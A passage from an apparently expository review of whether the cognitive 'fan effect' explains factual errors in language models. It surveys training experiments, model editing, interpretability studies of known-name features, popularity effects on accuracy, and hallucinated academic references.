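P is the relative popularity, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the popularity ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because the logarithm grows without limit and an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues used the constants from the artificial data to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the observed rate.

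The effect of length fits with key overlap. If a cue's key were the average of unrelated lists of numbers for its words, two seven-word cues that differed in one word would overlap by 6/7, or 0.86. With a relative length of 100, the overlap would be 0.99, and a matrix that only added up its facts would almost always favour the frequent answer. Real training is more selective, because a fact the model has already learned no longer changes the weights much.

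### Limits of the overshadowing law

No one appears to have published a detailed critique of the law, but the design has some weaknesses. In the location task, for example, a model learned that five different events had happened in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. The events had little in common except the question "Where was this event location?" A model that answered "Dubai" for the sixth event might have failed to learn that fact and guessed the most common answer. That error would reflect missing knowledge more than competition between two stored facts.

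The tests with ordinary sentences were also small. For each level of popularity, a task had ten sets of statements, each with a single rare fact, although the researchers averaged five runs. They acknowledge that nobody can yet measure popularity precisely in natural text, which makes the law hard to apply to a commercial model. They do give one example of the predicted effect of length. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

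The effect of model size is the most surprising part of the law. Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that larger models recalled them better. Both results could be right, since a larger model may know more facts overall and still favour the frequent answer when two cues are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to better compression, but their mathematical argument covers only popularity and length. The argument also concerns how well a model generalises from the frequent facts, so it is at best indirect evidence about errors on the rare ones.

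CoDA, a proposed remedy, works while the model is answering and requires no further training. It hides one word of the question at a time and compares the model's probabilities with and without that word. If hiding a word hardly changes the answer, the model is probably underusing that word. CoDA then favours the answers that the word makes more likely.

Suppose someone asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning. In this invented example, the model gives the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.50 and a suitable African researcher 0.10. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.02. Dividing each researcher's probability with the word by their probability without it gives 0.83 for Bengio and 5 for the African researcher, so CoDA chooses the African researcher. The rational analysis of memory uses a similar ratio to measure how strongly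 a cue points to a fact.

On questions about the dates of invented events, CoDA raised the accuracy of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters from 41% to 65%. When a text contradicted what the model had learned in training, accuracy in following the text rose from 9% to 27%. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 42.7% to 41.2%. The method depends on a distinctive word in the question, so it helps less when several facts fit the same cue equally well.

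Overshadowing is closer to Anderson's experiments on relative frequency than to the ordinary fan effect. The shared words always lead to two answers, and the researchers vary how often each one occurs. The number of statements containing the shared words does rise, from 3 at a ratio of 2:1 to 101 at 100:1, but the added statements all have the same answer, whereas a fan experiment would add different answers. The overshadowing experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of facts from the effect of that answer's frequency.

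### Several changed facts about one subject

Model-editing research comes closer to varying fan. Editing methods change particular facts by altering the model's weights without retraining it. MEMIT, a widely used method, treats part of the network as a matrix like the one above and calculates the change to it that best fits all the new facts.

A simple case shows why facts about one subject might interfere. If two facts have exactly the same key, the matrix must return the same result for both, and the average of the two answers gives the smallest squared error. With N such facts, each answer contributes 1/N to the average, the same share each fact has in an ordinary fan experiment.

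In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to change one, two or three facts about each subject in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, while keeping the total number of edits the same. Edits succeeded less often when each subject had more of them. In a further test, a later edit weakened an earlier one more when both were about the same subject than when they were about different subjects.

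Similar keys explain much of this interference. MEMIT takes a fact's key from the last token of the subject's name, before a left-to-right model has processed the words that follow. "James plays for" and "James is a citizen of" therefore produce nearly the same key. Duan and colleagues found similarities close to 1 between the keys of two edits about the same subject.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, found the same pattern when they edited 10,000 facts at once. Established methods became less accurate as the number of edited facts per subject rose. For a given fact, the edited matrix increasingly returned a mixture of that subject's answers, while facts about other subjects contributed very little. The accuracy of the researchers' own method, which coordinates the new answers with the keys, stayed stable.

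These results show that several facts about one subject can interfere in the weights even when each fact is edited only once, but they are weak evidence for a fan effect in normally trained models. Only three of the six methods that Duan and colleagues tested had a clear problem, and all three calculate keys in this way. The other three, including ordinary fine-tuning, showed little effect, although they were less successful overall. The models also held other facts about the subjects that nobody counted, and Dai and colleagues grouped subjects by the number of edits they happened to have instead of assigning that number.

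### The closest training experiment

Lu and colleagues ran a training experiment that closely resembles a fan experiment. They trained a model with 20 million parameters on a table of company records. In one condition, the model learned two attributes of the same companies, such as founding date and longitude. In another, it learned one attribute for one group of companies and the second attribute for a different group. The total number of facts was the same, but each company had two facts in the first condition and one in the second.

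The paper mainly discusses a different comparison, between learning two attributes together and learning each separately. When the attributes were unrelated, learning them together lowered the share of facts that the model remembered. But a model that learns one attribute has only half as many facts to store, so the total load could account for the drop. When the attributes were related, such as a company's type and the code for that type, learning them together improved memory. This resembles the experiment with Marty's bagpipes, in which a fact that connected the others did not slow people down.

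Even a direct comparison of the two conditions with equal numbers of facts would have a problem, because the model would have to learn twice as many company names when each company has one fact instead of two. The experiment also didn't test fans larger than two.

### Biographies with a fixed number of facts

Several research groups train models on biographies of invented people. This setup would suit a fan experiment because the researchers know every fact in the data and control how often each one appears. In the datasets described here, however, every person has the same number of facts.

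*Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes 100,000 people with a six-sentence biography each. Some versions include several biographies per person, but these reword the same facts, so they raise fact frequency without changing fan. *How do language models learn facts?* adapts this design and gives each person six attributes, including birthdate and employer. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) uses 2,000 people with five attributes each.

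These biographies would be a weak test of fan even if some people had more attributes than others. Each person has one birthplace and one employer, so a question about the birthplace has only one correct answer. In Anderson's list, "Where is the lawyer?" can have several. A comparable biography would list several cities where a person had lived.

No published training study seems to vary the number of such facts while presenting each one equally often. A study could do this with four groups of invented people, assigning names to the groups at random so that key overlap does not differ between them.

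| Group | Cities per person | Statements of each fact | Mentions of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Many facts | 16 | 50 | 800 |
| Single fact with extra mentions | 1 | 50 | 800 |
| Repeated fact | 1 | 800 | 800 |

The extra mentions in the third group would contain no information about the person, such as appearances in lists of names. The second and third groups would then have equal entity and fact frequency, and only the fan would differ. The fourth group would show the effect of repeating a single fact. All four groups should be in the same training run so they share a total load, and the facts should appear in mixed order because later training can erase what the model learned earlier. Each city would also have to be the answer equally often, or the model could do well by guessing common cities.

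If a person has lived in 16 cities and the model completes the sentence "She has lived in", the 16 correct answers must share the probability, so each gets at most 1/16 on average, even if the model has learned all of them perfectly. Yes/no questions about single cities avoid this problem. The questions whose correct answer is "no" would use cities that belong to other people in the same group, and the model would need practice with the question format on people outside the experiment.

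Lower log-odds for true cities in the many-facts group than in the group with extra mentions would be good evidence of a fan effect in the weights. If the model instead accepted more false cities in both of these groups than in the single-fact group, familiarity with the name would be the more likely cause. The researchers should test the model throughout training, because by the end it may answer every question correctly, leaving no difference to measure.

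## Measurements inside the model: familiar names and competing answers

Training experiments show that new facts can disturb old ones, but they don't show what happens inside a model as it answers. To study this, researchers record the model's representations at each layer and look for features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. They then strengthen or remove a feature as the model runs, or block attention between two parts of the text, and check whether the answer changes.

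### Names the model knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

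They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation into a small number of active features. For each feature, they compared the share of known names that activated it with the share of unknown names that did. A few features in the middle layers separated known from unknown names well for all four kinds of name.

One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". Both words of the invented title are familiar, so the features apparently respond to the whole name. But a feature that marks one name at a time can't detect a recombined foil such as "The pilot is in the park", where both parts are known and only the link between them is false.

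The features also affected whether the model answered. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. It refused almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and much less often than usual when they removed that feature from the weights. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The added signals were about twice as large as the representation, so these experiments show that the features can affect refusals but don't measure how much they normally do.

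Recognition may also influence which facts the model retrieves. Some parts of the attention mechanism copy facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attended more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the model knew the name.

### A famous researcher and the wrong paper

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how recognising a name prevents a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. A user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name, so these features stayed active and it declined to answer. The name "Michael Jordan" activated known-name features that suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers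 strengthened the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model has not learned the requested fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined to answer. Several known-name features were weakly active while the model processed the Karpathy question. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that question too.

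Karpathy and the paper are both real, so this is a hallucinated association unless some training text made the same mistake. Lindsey and colleagues think recognising the name switched off the refusal and the model then guessed a famous paper from the right field. This explanation doesn't depend on how many facts the model had learned about Karpathy. Any of his papers would have been a correct answer, so having learned more of them should have made the question easier, whereas a fan effect would have made it harder.

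The account of the refusal mechanism is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An unfamiliar name doesn't always lead to a refusal either. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. The paper proposes that some relations, such as a landmark's country, follow a regular pattern that lets a model produce a plausible answer for almost any name. The type of relation still predicted these errors when the analysis controlled for how much the invented names resembled real ones.

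### Recognition is not a count of facts

Ferrando and colleagues required only two correct answers for a name to count as known, so a person with two learned facts could get the same label as a person with two thousand. They did not test whether the known-name feature becomes stronger as the number of facts grows. The feature might instead respond to how often the name appears in text. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their study of scholarly references did not separate the number of facts from frequency either, because their measure of a topic's size reflects both.

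Models may have some information about how many facts they know. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) tested this by asking models to recall all of a person's diary entries in order. A model without information about the number of entries might stop too early or invent extra ones. All the tested models showed that they knew how much to recall once they were large enough. This result does not show whether each entry becomes harder to verify as the number of entries grows, or whether known-name features encode the count.

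Researchers could settle this with the four groups of invented people proposed for a training experiment. They would measure the known-name feature for people with 16 cities and for people with one city but just as many mentions. If the feature were equally strong in both groups, it would depend on the number of mentions. Recognition could still contribute to false alarms like GPT-4.1's, but that would be an effect of the name's familiarity, not of fan.

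### Wrong answers that resemble memories

Some internal signals concern individual facts. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature active just before the answer that distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also reports internal differences between facts a model is about to recall correctly and facts it has forgotten. A model that recognises Karpathy's name could therefore still contain a signal that it can't recall his papers.

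These signals are less useful when the wrong answer comes from a real association. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training data often mentions the two together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model on 12,293 questions. The researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if the model's probabilities changed more than the average for correct answers.

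Llama-3 gave 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 other wrong answers. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, existing detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at distinguishing the other wrong answers from correct ones, but 0.48 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations. After training to refuse, the model refused in 82% of the cases involving other errors and 33% of those involving associated hallucinations.

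The Obama example resembles a fan effect because the competing answer comes from another fact about the same person. But the blocking test shows only that an answer depended on the name. The answer would also depend on the name if the model predicted a birthplace from the sound of the surname, even if it had stored no facts about the person.

Associated hallucinations made up 1% of Llama-3's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of its answers about those with the most. Correct answers rose from 5% to 52%, so the number of correct answers per associated hallucination fell from about five to just under four. Most of the increase in associated hallucinations could mean that the model knows more about popular subjects and uses that knowledge more often. Page views are also closer to a measure of entity frequency than of fan.

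### Several right answers at once

A question with several right answers is the closest thing in this research to a cue with a high fan. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In each layer, they converted the output of attention and the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, into scores for possible next words. These scores show which answers each component makes more or less likely.

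For a question about cities in China, the process works roughly as follows:

1. In the middle layers, attention carries information about China to the position where the next answer will appear.
2. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raise the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, even if the model has already listed some of them.
3. From about the 28th layer, attention lowers the scores of the cities already listed, and the MLPs strengthen this effect.

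The answers already listed also help the model find new ones. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the first answer, the MLPs gave less support to the second and third answers.

Several facts about one cue can therefore be active at the same time, as theories of spreading activation assume. This doesn't show that each fact's activation weakens as the number of facts increases, because Yan and Jia always asked for three answers and did not compare subjects with different numbers of facts. They also tracked only the answers the model went on to give, so a famous singer's other fifty songs, and songs by similar singers, might also become active without being measured.

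They also analysed only cases in which all three answers were correct. For Llama-3, that left 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists and 1,285 of 8,790 actors. Strict marking and outdated data explain some of the failures, but harmful competition would be most likely to appear in the discarded cases. Yan and Jia suggest studying wrong answers next.

The task is also less strict than a fan test because any of an artist's songs is acceptable, so having several of them active helps. For a fan test, researchers could ask whether an artist recorded a particular song, and compare artists with few known songs to artists with many. The songs in the questions would need to be equally frequent in the training data.

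### How many facts fit behind one name

Small artificial models give a more direct prediction about the number of facts per subject. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn one answer for each of several relations, such as a person's birthplace, occupation and native language. They proved that a single representation of the person can hold all the answers added together. A small MLP then picks out the answer for the requested relation.

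For N people with R facts each, a person's representation needs a length proportional to R × log N. Doubling the facts per person doubles this length, but going from 1,000 people to 2,000 adds only 10%, because each person has a separate representation that must hold all the facts about them. In the memory matrix, by contrast, any subject with a similar key can cause interference.

The researchers confirmed the relationship by training models with different representation lengths and numbers of relations. They also froze the MLP and gave the people new representations for an entirely new set of facts. The MLP still picked the right answers, so it had learned a general way of selecting facts.

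In such a model, recall should fail once a person has more facts than the representation is long enough to hold. The wrong answers should often be other facts about the same person, since these are what the representation contains. This would resemble a fan effect on accuracy. But a model with spare capacity might show no effect until it neared its limit, whereas people already slow down when the number of facts linked to a cue rises from one to two.

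In each of these artificial models, every person also has the same number of facts, and each question has exactly one answer. In a large language model, a name often consists of several tokens and has no single stored representation. Ravfogel and colleagues think a similar sum might form in the middle layers.

### A rare name and a famous one

The competing answers can also be two people. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt describing Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who founded several companies. The model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". At the final layer, the words that best matched its internal state centred on Musk. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that descriptions like "technology entrepreneur" pulled the representation towards the more famous person because training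 texts often connect them with him.

This single example has several possible causes. The two men share a first name, and the model may never have learned anything about Ganor, in which case no correct memory was competing with Musk. The explanation also relies on how often Musk appears with such descriptions. If fan were the cause, the relevant cue would be "technology entrepreneur", and each additional entrepreneur should weaken the cue's link to all of them, including Musk. The example is closer to the overshadowing experiments, in which a frequent answer displaced a rare one.

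The study's statistical evidence mostly concerns ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river. Across 750 test items per model, errors were more common when the final internal state matched the wrong meaning. The correlation between alignment with the right meaning and the error rate was −0.86, which is unsurprisingly strong because the model calculates its answer from that same state. The four models in the main test had at most about one billion parameters.

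### Overlap between the parts of a question

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used overlap between a model's internal representations to predict errors before asking the question. In one test, they represented a fact by the model's internal state after an English prompt such as "the capital of Spain is". They represented a language by the directions in which the model's internal states varied most when it read ordinary text in that language. The more a fact overlapped with a language, the less accurately the model answered in that language. This held for every language tested with Llama-3.2-3B, and for every language except Chinese with Qwen2.5-14B.

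In another test, the models had to combine two facts they already knew, such as who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They again made more errors when the two overlapped more. When the researchers grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 in the Llama model. Averaging over groups hides much of the variation between questions, so overlap predicts individual answers less well than it predicts group averages.

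These results concern the parts that a model has to combine, not rival facts about one person, so they don't involve fan. They still support the general idea that similar representations interfere, which the training experiments with invented towns also found.

The theory behind them does suggest a way to study it. It predicts that errors increase with the sum of a part's overlaps with all the other parts. If the parts are facts about a person and every pair overlaps by 0.1, the sum for each fact is 0.1 when there are two facts and 1.9 when there are twenty. Lu, Zhang and colleagues divide this sum by the number of parts so that questions with more parts do not automatically score higher, which gives 0.05 and 0.095 in this example. For a fan experiment, the undivided sum would be more useful, because dividing removes most of the effect of having more facts.

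### A prediction for facts in the prompt

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, treat attention as retrieval from memory, with most of the weight going to the best match, and calculate how far the right memory has to stand out. Without their additional term for context, the right memory receives at least a share 1 − ε of the attention if

Δ ≥ (1/β) × ln[(1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε]

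Here Δ is how much better its match is than the nearest competitor's, N is the number of memories, and β determines how strongly attention concentrates on the best match. With β at 1 and a required share of 95%, Δ must be at least 2.9 for two memories and 6.4 for 32.

The formula covers the worst case, in which all the competitors match equally well. But in a fan experiment that asks whether the doctor is in the park, other facts about the doctor or the park match partly, and the rest hardly match at all. The table below applies softmax to this example, using invented match scores of 8 for the right fact, 4 for a fact that shares one word with it, and 0 for any other.

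| Facts in the list | Fan of each person and place | Attention on the right fact |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 99% |
| 32 | 2 | 96% |
| 32 | 4 | 89% |
| 64 | 1 | 98% |
| 128 | 1 | 96% |

In this example, raising the fan from one to two reduces attention as much as making the list four times longer. Researchers could test the prediction in any model whose attention they can record, by varying fan while keeping list length constant and then doing the reverse. Choraria and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-3-8B, but they examined how context narrows down the relevant memories and did not vary fan.

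No fact completely matches a recombined foil. With 32 facts and a fan of one, the two facts that share a word with the foil get 78% of the attention. With a fan of four, eight such facts get 95%. The model then retrieves a mixture that contains both the doctor and the park, and later layers have to detect that the two came from different facts. If this causes false alarms, they should become more common as the partial matches get more attention.

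The calculation assumes that the model finds a fact by its words. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), models instead find facts in a prompt by their order, using internal addresses that get closer together as the list grows. If models rely mainly on these addresses, a longer list should cause confusion even when no two facts share a word, and raising the fan without lengthening the list should matter much less.

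## Factual errors about well-known and obscure entities

Language models are usually most accurate about famous people. Any explanation of factual errors based on the fan effect has to account for this, because models should be least accurate about famous people if each new fact about a person made the others harder to retrieve. Most studies of these errors measure how often text mentions a subject, an answer or both together, so they test the fan effect only indirectly.

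### Accuracy rises with popularity

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for some questions. Removing the documents clearly lowered accuracy on questions that originally had many of them, so the documents themselves improved accuracy.

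This count is close to fact frequency, although only a third of the documents in a manual check contained enough information to answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues also looked at questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. For these, accuracy no longer depended on how many documents mentioned the subject, so a famous subject did not help with a rare fact. A fan effect should lower accuracy for famous subjects, because they have more competing facts. But accuracy on rare facts is already low, so it has little room to fall.

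*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 14,000 questions of 16 types and measured each subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. For a late version of GPT-3, popularity and accuracy correlated at roughly 0.4, and the model correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. The correlation was weak for questions whose answers are easy to guess. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, and on questions about colour they often gave a common answer such as red.

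Newer models show the same pattern. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores the individual claims in longer texts that models wrote about rivers, natural disasters and cars. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. A Llama model scored 0.58 on popular rivers and 0.25 on rare ones.

According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), models recall the names of prominent entities much better than those of obscure ones, but prominence improves their recall of founding years only slightly. The paper suggests that models learn a fact only if that fact is itself mentioned often enough, however famous its subject is. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years and to fewer than 1% of those about capitals, probably because almost any year looks plausible.

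None of this rules out a fan effect, because text also repeats a famous person's facts more often. Suppose an obscure person has 5 facts and a famous person has 100, and the training data state the tested fact twice for the obscure person and 1,000 times for the famous one. If base-level activation in ACT-R grows with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, the famous person's fact gains ln(1,000/2) = 6.2. With half of the attention on the name, the higher fan reduces its activation by only 0.5 × ln(100/5) = 1.5. The model would retrieve the famous person's fact more easily despite a real fan effect.

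Two studies found little or no relation between popularity and accuracy, but neither is a clear exception. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined statements that GPT-4.1 generated about entities, including those mentioned in its earlier statements. About 75% were accurate, and quality did not fall significantly for obscure entities. However, the study tested only facts the model produced, so it could miss those the model was unable to recall.

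The other study, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), concerns medical coding, where a model has to give the code number for a concept in a text. It reports a correlation of only −0.04 between a concept's frequency in hospital discharge summaries and how often the model invented a code for it. But a summary may mention a disease without its code, so the link between a common disease and its code can still be rare.

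### When the wrong answer is the popular one

The answer's popularity may matter as well as the subject's. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page about it, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer.

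About 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, and 20 to 40% appeared with the subject more often. For example, a model asked who directed a film might name a better-known director or the film's producer. The researchers conclude that models tend to give familiar entities when they make mistakes.

The first figure is less striking than it seems, because about half of the wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones even if popularity had no influence and the model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones. The results for the five open models show where they exceed one half.

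| Questions about | Wrong answer more popular than the right one | Wrong answer appears with the subject more often |
|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performers | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Players' birthplaces | 69–79% | 33–47% |

Only the birthplaces are consistently far above half. Wrong directors and performers rarely had a stronger link to the film or song than the correct ones. The median values for ChatGPT's errors are also mixed.

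| Questions about | Popularity of the right answer | Popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | Articles naming the subject and the right answer | Articles naming the subject and the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 21 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Song performers | 31.5 | 39 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Players' birthplaces | 75 | 186 | 1 | 1 |

When ChatGPT named the wrong director for a film, the person it named was typically much less well known than the actual director. ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so these errors may come from an unusual set of films. Still, they contradict the idea that models generally replace the right answer with a more famous one.

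When the open models named the wrong director or performer, in most cases that person had no recorded link to the film or song. For every model, the median number of Wikipedia articles that named both the person and the work was zero or one. An error caused by fan should usually involve another fact about the subject, such as the film's producer. Training text outside Wikipedia may link some of these people to the works, but many of the answers were probably guesses.

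The birthplaces look even more like guesses. ChatGPT answered 8,667 birthplace questions incorrectly but named only about 1,150 different cities. A model with no information about a player can do fairly well by naming a large city, since many players come from large cities.

Such a preference should be strongest where models have learned least. Suppose a famous director is ten times as common an answer as the right one. If the model's memory of the film is weak and favours the right director by a factor of only three, the odds are still 10 to 3 for the famous one, whereas a factor of 1,000 would make them 100 to 1 for the right one. This fits the results for basketball, where accuracy was lowest and wrong answers were most often popular ones. The explanation does not require facts about the player to compete with one another.

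Models can prefer a popular answer even when the correct one is among the options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, whose Wikipedia page has about a third as many views on the study's scale. This bias concerns the frequency of the answers and resembles overshadowing, but the study did not vary how often each answer appeared in training.

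### The comparison closest to a fan test

One comparison by Ni and colleagues comes close to a fan test. They argue that a fact is easier to learn if it is the main thing people say about its subject. A film's director is often its dominant association, for instance, while a player's birthplace is one detail among many. To measure this, they divided the number of articles that name both subject and answer by the subject's popularity. They then grouped questions with similar co-occurrence and split each group in half by this ratio. Accuracy was higher in the half with the higher ratio.

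This looks like Anderson's finding that speed depends on a fact's share of the repetitions. If co-occurrence were constant within a group, a higher ratio could only come from a less popular subject, so less popular subjects would have an advantage.

However, in another analysis in the same paper, which held co-occurrence and the popularity of the right answer constant, models answered questions about more popular subjects at least as accurately in all 15 combinations of model and question type. The correlations between subject popularity and accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.32.

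The grouping may explain the contradiction. Suppose two films each have pages in 20 languages, but one shares 90 articles with its director and the other shares 12. Their ratios are 4.5 and 0.6. If both films fall into the same group, the first counts as more focused only because its fact is more frequent. Narrower groups would reduce this problem. The number of language editions is also a poor proxy for the number of facts, so even a consistent result would not have established a fan effect.

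### Confidence in wrong answers

The same study measured the models' confidence as the average probability of the tokens in each answer. When a model named the wrong director or performer, its confidence tended to be higher if that name appeared with the subject more often. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of subject and answer. They were strongest in ChatGPT and did not weaken as the Qwen models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The correlations for birthplaces were near zero, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear in the same article.

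This suggests that real associations produce some of the most confident errors, even though most wrong answers have no such link. It doesn't show that having more associations makes errors more likely. Ni and colleagues stress that their results are correlational and that they had no access to the training data.

Co-occurrence is more a sign that an answer is right than that it is wrong. Alone, it correctly sorted 88% of the answers about films and 87% of those about songs into right and wrong, compared with 82% and 81% for the models' own probabilities. Combining confidence with all three popularity measures lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. Most of that drop came from correcting overconfidence in general, since a standard method that ignores popularity lowered the average to 0.305. But that method left the share of correctly sorted answers at 77%, while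 adding the popularity measures raised it to 84%.

### Citations recalled from memory

Academic references make it easier to see which part of an answer is wrong. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, which had no search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

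For the real papers, Niimi used a language model to measure how similar each generated reference was to the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same. Similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, and the fitted line rose by about 0.20 for each tenfold increase in citations. Each citation usually repeats the same authors and title, so the study is mainly about fact frequency. The analysis did not include the number of papers per author.

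The model also recalled some details more reliably than others. Among the 68 partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 was more likely to get the title and first author right as citations increased, even at fairly low counts. It mostly got co-authors and journals wrong below about 1,000 citations. Its accuracy on the publication year was almost unrelated to citations (r = 0.04), and Niimi suggests that it guesses a likely year for the topic. People often mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary text, but rarely its volume or page numbers, so fact frequency could explain these differences too.

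Niimi estimates that GPT-4.1's references become nearly perfect once a paper has about 1,250 citations. The estimate is rough, because the model also made mistakes with papers that had 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the last case, it credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which does not exist. Goodfellow's group published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and the model apparently mixed these with similarly titled reviews by other researchers.

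This is closer to a fan effect than to a simple lack of knowledge, since one topic and one first author lead to several papers. But the titles are also nearly identical, and similar keys can interfere even when each belongs to a single fact. To separate the fan effect from the effect of similarity, Niimi would have needed authors with equally many well-cited papers on clearly different topics. One example also can't show how often such mixtures occur.

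In another example, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent marketing paper by combining authors from one real study with part of the title of another and the name of a real journal. The prompt had not suggested this combination, so the model itself generated an error similar to the recombined foils it accepted in yes/no tests, although it also invented some of the details.

The sample is small, and the model chose the papers itself, so many obscure papers that it could not describe at all may be missing. The citation thresholds could therefore differ in a test where researchers choose the papers.

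### Invented references in published papers

Made-up references have also entered the scientific literature in large numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that no scholarly database contained. Ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases also produce unmatched titles, so they used the rate before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later increase to the models. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

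In the arXiv papers, author names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. Many of these names were apparently invented along with the titles. The researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The models therefore seem to attach invented papers to prominent scholars.

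The number of papers someone has written approximates fan, since each paper is a different fact about that person. But prominent scholars also have more citations, and Zhao and colleagues did not separate the effect of paper count from that of citation count. They found some evidence that the valid references in the same papers also favoured productive and highly cited authors. A general preference for prominent names would explain the pattern in both valid and invented references, whereas interference among facts would explain it only in the invented ones.

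Name matching may add to the difference. When an invented name happens to match a real researcher's, the match is more likely to look convincing if that researcher has published many papers near the topic. Zhao and colleagues reduced false matches by requiring the citing paper to resemble the researcher's earlier work, but false matches to researchers who have written a lot are still more likely to pass this test.

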